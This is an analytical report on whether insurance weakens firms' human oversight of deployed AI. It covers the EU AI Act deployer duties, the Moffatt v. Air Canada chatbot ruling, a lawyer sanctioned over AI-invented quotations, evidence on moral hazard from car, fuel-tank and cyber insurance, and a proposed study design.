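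The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Lexgo's *The AI Act's Transparency Obligations* (2026). But a business can comply and its chatbot can still quote the wrong price.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and much less on how much human review it gets, so a chatbot that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. The European Commission explains in its draft that a vendor can't escape the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to check the output. Leaving a shop's chatbot unsupervised all night doesn't make it high-risk.

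For the kinds of AI in earlier examples, the position is roughly this:

| Use of AI | Does Article 26 apply? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that quotes fares, prices or refund rules | No |
| Agent that pays suppliers | No |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software that scores a consumer's credit | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software that reads mammograms | Probably, from 2 August 2028 |

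The insured model that replaces a bank's property valuers in Munich Re's advertisement is harder to classify. It values houses and doesn't assess people, but the Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. The model could therefore be high-risk if it feeds into an automatic lending decision.

All deployers in the EU, including those with ordinary chatbots, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A shop could meet this duty with a training session and still have nobody checking its chatbot's answers. For most of the errors that firms insure, the pressure to check must come from elsewhere, such as customers' claims.

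### What the tribunal decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a passenger who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied within a week, but didn't get the refund.

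The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The duty came from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site, but could not explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

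The C$650.88 in damages was the difference between the C$1,630.36 paid for the two tickets and the C$979.48 they would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Business Law Today points out that this wasn't a court decision but calls the case a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

Because the test is negligence, a deployer could in principle defend itself with evidence of checking. An airline that had tested its chatbot on each of its fare rules and corrected the mistakes it found could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't show how much testing would have been enough.

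The size of the award in Moffatt gives firms much less reason to check than the principle does. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a million answers a year and a human review of each costs C$0.50. Reviewing them all would cost C$500,000, as much as 616 awards like Moffatt's. Even if the chatbot misled 1,000 passengers a year and reviewers caught every mistake, full review would save money only if more than six in ten of those passengers would otherwise have claimed and won. Few people would pursue a claim for 15 months over C$650.

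Testing is much easier to justify than reviewing the chatbot's answers. Labelling 2,000 answers at C$5 each costs about as much as 12 awards, and asking the chatbot a few dozen questions about fare rules before launch costs less than one award. An airline that considered only small claims would therefore test its chatbot but not review its answers, and that may well be the right choice.

Insurance makes little difference to single awards of this size, because they are smaller than most business deductibles and the firm pays them itself. It matters more when many customers sue together. A class action by 10,000 passengers could result in C$6.5 million in damages against an airline, enough to justify a good deal of checking, but liability insurance would pay most of it.

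### A lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers have a stricter, personal duty. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A judge can punish a breach and normally holds the law firm jointly responsible. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers may use generative AI, but relying on its output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach their general duty of competence.

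In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California appeal mentioned earlier, the court held that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in anything filed with a court. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI tools to check the result for errors, but he hadn't read it through himself before filing. It contained 21 invented quotations. The court imposed a $10,000 sanction, which insurance policies may exclude, and sent its opinion to the State Bar, which disciplines lawyers.

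The court also refused to award the other side's lawyers their fees, because they hadn't reported the invented quotations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court.

Checking the brief would have been cheap by comparison. At 15 minutes each, a lawyer could have looked up its 23 quotations in under six hours. At $400 an hour, that comes to $2,300, so a $10,000 sanction alone makes checking worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 23%. That chance is fairly high, since an opponent or a judge's clerk can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. A customer who gets a wrong answer about refunds has no opponent to check it for her. Courts still keep finding invented citations, so some lawyers either don't know the risk or underrate it.

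### Whether a firm can insure a fine

National law determines whether an insurer may pay a fine, and the rules vary even within Europe. Article 12 of Italy's private insurance code prohibits insurance against administrative penalties. *The price of data security*, a 2018 guide by the law firm DLA Piper and the broker Aon, covered 30 European countries and found that fines under the EU's data protection law were generally insurable in only two, Finland and Norway. They were not insurable in 20, and in the rest the position was unclear.

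The guide predates the AI Act, but fines for breaching Article 26 are also administrative fines, so the same national rules probably apply. An Italian employer fined for leaving its CV-sorting software unsupervised would have to pay the fine itself. A Finnish employer might be able to claim on its insurance if the policy covered fines and the breach wasn't deliberate.

For chatbots, consumer law is likely to matter more. California's Insurance Code prohibits insurers from paying penalties that public prosecutors win under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. If a shop didn't honour prices its chatbot advertised, its insurance could therefore cover customers' claims but not these penalties.

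An uninsurable fine preserves some reason to check even when cover removes every other. In the basic model, let F be the fine and f(e) the chance of having to pay it, which falls as the firm does more checking. The firm now checks until

-p'(e)(1-a)L - f'(e)F = c'(e).

With full cover (a = 1), only the second term remains. If the insurer could also pay the whole fine, that term would disappear too, and the firm would again have no financial reason to check.

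Suppose the AI in the earlier worked example screened job applications instead of answering customers, with the same costs. With 60% cover, the firm gains $18,000 a year by ending human review. If ending it also breached Article 26, an uninsurable fine of $300,000 would outweigh the gain once the yearly chance of being fined exceeded 6%. If the insurer could pay 60% of the fine, that threshold would rise to 15%. Nobody knows what the real chance will be, since authorities can't fine a deployer under Article 26 before December 2027.

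Article 99 also lists factors for authorities to consider when they set a fine. One is any financial benefit from the breach, so the wages a firm saved by dismissing its reviewers could increase the fine. Another is what the firm did to reduce the harm to those affected. Quick compensation from an insurer might therefore lower the fine, even in a country where the insurer is not allowed to pay the fine itself.

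The fine preserves more checking when the authority can see how carefully the overseer works. If the authority looks only for a named overseer with a training certificate, appointing one lowers the firm's chance of a fine, and reviewing the AI's output carelessly doesn't raise it. If the authority asked for the logs and knew the AI's error rate, it could judge the overseer by how often she overrides the AI, as an insurer can.

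## What has been measured about insured firms' care

The basic model predicts that, other things being equal, a deployer with cover checks its AI less. None of the insurers, brokers, lawyers and economists cited so far reports having tested this by comparing human oversight at deployers with and without AI cover. The closest evidence is Riskified's account of merchants that cut manual review after buying a chargeback guarantee, but that account has no comparison group. Researchers have, however, measured how insurance affects care in older markets.

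### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Firms that buy AI to save labour cut some review whether or not they are insured. Newsmax reports that Armilla's Phil Dawson mentioned a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to take out a special policy instead. The firm had apparently decided to give the agent an employee's work before it found suitable cover, so it would be wrong to blame the policy for any drop in human review.

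The firms that buy cover may also differ from those that don't. Managers who worry about AI errors may be more likely both to check for them and to insure against them, and insurers prefer such clients. But a firm that knows its chatbot is unreliable has the most to gain from cover, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, describe a study with this difficulty, in which banks in Kansas's deposit insurance scheme failed more often than others. The scheme might have attracted risky banks or made ordinary ones take more risks.

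The bias can hide moral hazard completely. Suppose that, without cover, careful firms review 70% of their chatbots' answers and careless ones 30%, and that cover lowers each figure by 10 percentage points. If 80% of the firms that buy cover are careful, but only 40% of the firms that don't, insured firms review 52% of answers on average and uninsured firms 46%. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that insurance makes firms more careful, although it made every buyer review fewer answers.

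### Drivers who had to buy insurance

A law that makes people buy insurance removes much of this problem, because the buyers did not choose to insure. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, working paper 2003, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2004) used the spread of such laws across the United States between 1970 and 1998. It estimated that compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. It then used the laws as an *instrument*, counting only the changes in insurance that the laws had caused, and estimated that a one-point rise in the share of uninsured drivers reduced road deaths by about 2%, or 26 a year in an average state.

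By that estimate, a law that insured another 2.4% of drivers should have raised deaths by about 5%. But the direct comparison of deaths with and without the laws doesn't clearly show a rise. One version found fewer deaths under the laws and another found more, and either result could easily be chance. Only a version that also accounted for how states enforced the laws found a statistically significant increase. Cohen and Dehejia explain that drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and probably drove more carefully to avoid attention. This is plausible, but it means the main finding depends heavily on the statistical method. The estimated effect of uninsured drivers was also no longer significant when they used only the four years around each law, a third of the data.

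They found a clearer effect from "no-fault" laws, which limit an injured person's right to sue the driver responsible. These laws raised deaths by about 6%. Earlier researchers, some of whom found no effect or the opposite one, had not separated no-fault laws from the compulsory insurance that usually came with them. *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, links higher compulsory minimum cover to higher death rates. Raising the minimum is like raising the insured share a in the basic model, but other differences between states might explain the association.

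Drivers risk their own lives in an accident, so they have a strong reason to take care even when fully insured. If cover made some of them careless, it might have a greater effect on a firm whose chatbot misquotes a refund, where no lives are at stake. But the estimate applies only to people who bought insurance because the law required it. The closest equivalent for AI cover is a small supplier that buys it because a large customer insists, and a firm that chooses to buy cover might behave differently.

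### Fuel tanks that insurers could inspect

Underground fuel tanks at petrol stations corrode and leak into groundwater. In the late 1980s, new US federal rules made owners prove that they could pay for the damage. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded by setting up public funds that paid for clean-ups in return for a small fee, typically $100 per tank a year. The fee was the same for an old steel tank as for a new double-walled one.

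By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from 1 July 1995 its owners had to buy private insurance. Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records on about 236,000 tanks. Safe and risky owners had not sorted themselves between public and private cover, because the subsidised funds had been so cheap that practically every owner used them, and Michigan's owners then had to leave theirs.

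After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the neighbouring states. Yin and colleagues estimated that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. They thought it unlikely that privately insured owners were hiding more leaks, because an owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day, and buyers of petrol stations usually had the soil tested.

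The private insurers' prices explain the improvement. One large insurer charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 to insure a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more, but saved its owner over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after allowing for interest. Owners therefore closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked. These prices are an example of the premium P(e) in the basic model, with a discount larger than the cost of the precaution.

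The study shows that insurance that charges for risk leads to fewer losses than insurance that ignores it. It doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been, because owners in all three states had cover throughout. A deployer that pays a flat premium is like the Illinois station owners, whose insurance ignored risk.

The public funds also officially required owners to meet federal technical standards. But an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not necessarily use their power to withhold payment. Owners and state legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left the pollution in the ground. An AI insurer would have the same difficulty if it never enforced its conditions, perhaps because refusing to pay would hurt a firm's customers.

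### Two accounts of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the type of insurance most similar to AI cover, and the evidence on it conflicts. In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) studied large and medium-sized American companies in the S&P 1500 index, using security ratings from SecurityScorecard, which monitors firms for weaknesses such as late software updates. Among companies near the lower end of the spending range, those without cyber insurance spent more when their risk was higher, while insured ones did not. Insured companies also tended to have higher risk and suffer more attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that firms use cyber insurance as a substitute for better defences.

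That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on security, so the working paper uses general overheads and research spending instead, which include much besides security. Companies that expected attacks may also have been more likely to buy insurance, and Oyima-Antseleve acknowledges that this adverse selection could be part of the explanation.

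Pain and Romanosky (2026) reach a more favourable view in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association. They cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending in order to apply for cyber insurance. The figure is weaker evidence than a measurement, because the companies were describing their own behaviour and an industry body published the report. But companies had a clear reason to spend more, since insurers often require minimum security standards before offering cover.

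Both accounts could be right. A company might install better login security to qualify for a policy, then postpone its next improvement because the policy would cover losses from an attack. The survey would record the first decision, and Oyima-Antseleve's comparison might pick up the second. Similarly, a company could test its chatbot to get cover, then stop reviewing the chatbot's answers.

Pain and Romanosky also concede that insurers have limited visibility into their clients' security and struggle to tell good risks from bad. In another survey, nearly a third of respondents didn't know their policies included free risk-management services. Free help from an AI insurer, such as testing, might also go unused.

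They also contrast insurers with vendors that guarantee a single security product. An insurer pays for the whole incident, including harm to other people, so it gains from any improvement in the client's defences. A vendor that guarantees its AI's performance has reason to care mainly about its own system's accuracy. If the guarantee measures raw accuracy, the vendor gains nothing when the deployer reviews answers more carefully.

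### What an AI insurer can see

The insurers in these studies could observe very different amounts of care:

| Insurance | Main precaution | What the insurer could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1970–98 | Careful driving | Accidents, but hardly any driving | More deaths with more insured drivers, on the main estimate |
| Public fuel-tank funds | Replacing old tanks | The tank's age and type, which the fee ignored | More leaks than under private cover |
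| Private fuel-tank cover | Replacing old tanks | The tank's age and type, which set the premium | Over 20% fewer leaks |
| Cyber | Updates, login security, staff training | Some weaknesses from outside, little inside the firm | Conflicting evidence |

CSIS, an American policy institute, argues that AI insurers can't tell which models their clients run and for what purposes, how the clients govern them, or whether the controls that clients claim to have exist. It says insurers therefore can't price moral hazard or adverse selection. This describes general insurers better than specialists such as Armilla and Munich Re, which examine a model before they cover it. CSIS also reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. But without a way to verify the answers, Beazley would still be relying on what clients say about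 themselves.

Testing is the easiest of the three kinds of human oversight for an insurer to see, because it leaves a dated report and the insurer can repeat the test. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a post for the Institute for Law and AI, Trout (2026) points out that insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which they can't do with a nuclear power station. But the next model update may make a test result worthless, so it doesn't last as long as a double-walled tank.

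An insurer can also check some of a deployer's monitoring, such as whether it keeps logs and labels a sample of outputs each week, much as it can check that a petrol station has a working leak detector. Trout reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires and now scan their clients' systems continuously, with help from large cloud providers. An AI insurer could do something similar, but would find it harder to learn whether anybody acts when accuracy falls.

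Human review of AI output is most like careful driving. Some car insurers now use sensors to record how a customer drives, but no sensor measures how much attention a reviewer is paying. The nearest substitute is to plant errors in the output and count how many the reviewer catches.

If these comparisons hold, an AI insurer that rewards the precautions it can observe will keep firms testing and doing some monitoring, but the quality of their reviews will decline, even though the number on record might not. Nobody has tested this prediction. AI errors are also harder to trace than fuel leaks, because a leak eventually shows up in the soil, while many wrong answers never lead to a claim.

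### When insurance might improve on weak incentives

Moral hazard reduces care most in firms that would have checked properly without insurance, and many firms wouldn't have. Trout's longer paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. The insurer has more to correct if a firm's incentives were already poor, for example because the firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes or its managers are too optimistic about rare disasters.

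The bookkeeper in the earlier example has $50,000 and uses an AI that could cause clients a $300,000 loss. Suppose the chance of this is 5% a year without human review and 1% with it, and review costs $8,000 a year. Without insurance, the bookkeeper can't lose more than $50,000, so review saves only $2,000 a year on average and isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the clients insist on full insurance. An insurer that can see whether somebody reviews the work would charge $3,000 a year with review and $15,000 without, before its mark-up. Review would then save the bookkeeper $12,000 a year, so insurance makes it worthwhile.

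If the insurer can't tell whether the bookkeeper reviews the work, it charges $15,000 either way and the bookkeeper still doesn't review. The clients are no safer, but the insurer now compensates them. Insurance does more harm at a firm that can pay for its own mistakes, like the firm in the chatbot example, because such a firm was reviewing before it bought the policy.

Trout finds much less potential for insurers to improve matters where accidents are small or involve a firm's product, because market forces already push the firm to take care. Most wrong answers from a shop's chatbot fit this description, since the losses are small and customers who notice the mistake can shop elsewhere. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hurt people outside the market, and applies the argument to the companies that build the most advanced AI, not to the businesses that deploy it.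 The argument therefore gives little reason to expect insurance to improve the checking of ordinary chatbots.

In the Institute for Law and AI post, Trout argues that even crude pricing helps. If premiums depend only on a company's size and how widely it uses AI, a company that uses more AI pays more, which may limit how much it deploys. Such pricing doesn't reward the company for reviewing what the AI produces.

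Trout also credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with a large part in halving American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers clearly liable. But machinery and working practices improved in the same years, and there is no uninsured group for comparison.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in a way that encourages firms to reduce them. Trout, who is answering them, concedes that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer with the same concern might prefer its clients not to keep labelled samples, since a record of 400 known errors would help a claimant's lawyer. Liability cover could then weaken monitoring even if the client wanted to continue it.

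Trout, who works for the insurer AIUC, wrote both of these works. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC didn't fund it. The disagreement with CSIS is also smaller than it first appears, because CSIS wants insurers to act as regulators too, and proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify firms' controls.

### A study that would settle the question

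A researcher could record how much human oversight each firm did in the year before it bought AI cover and the year after, and do the same for similar firms that bought none. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, use this method, called *difference-in-differences*, to study how companies change their security after a ransomware attack. Here, buying cover would take the place of the attack. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

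| Share of AI answers that a person reviews | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that buy cover | 60% | 35% | -25 points |
| Similar firms without cover | 58% | 45% | -13 points |

The fall in review at firms without cover shows how much it would have fallen anyway as AI improved and managers cut costs. The remaining 12 points of the buyers' 25-point fall would be the effect of cover, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed alike.

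To make that assumption reasonable, the researcher should match firms on industry, size, the job the AI does, its error rate and how long they have used it. The record should also start well before the purchase. If firms add checks to qualify for a policy, as the cyber survey suggests, data from only the last few months before the purchase would overstate their usual level of review.

Matching can't rule out that a firm buys cover because it is already planning to dismiss its reviewers. A change in cover that firms didn't choose, as in Michigan, would provide a better test. HSB's partner insurers planned to add AI cover to ordinary business policies once regulators approved, and if approval comes at different times in different states, similar firms will gain cover on different dates. Researchers could also study firms that lose cover. According to CSIS, state insurance commissioners have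 approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A firm whose policy renews in January could therefore lose its cover six months before one that renews in July, for reasons unrelated to its chatbot. Researchers would have to ask managers whether they knew about the change.

An insurer could produce clearer evidence by randomly offering willing clients a deductible of either $500 or $5,000 and comparing how much AI output each group reviews. This would show the effect of having more or less cover, but not the effect of being insured at all.

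Data on firms' checking should come from logs, because an insured firm has a reason to exaggerate its checking in a questionnaire. Useful measures include the share of outputs that someone opened before release, the dates of tests, the size of labelled samples, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. An insurer normally has data only on its own clients, but a company that hosts customer-service chatbots could supply logs for firms with and without cover.

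If the change in review varies between firms with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the study would need about 100 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect. Detecting a 5-point effect with the same probability would take about 565 in each. The standard deviation is a guess, which a small pilot could replace with a measured one.

The researcher would also need the AI's error rate and the cost of each review to separate wasteful cuts in checking from sensible ones. Comparing insured firms that pay flat premiums with those whose premiums depend on their checking would show whether the fuel-tank result applies to AI.
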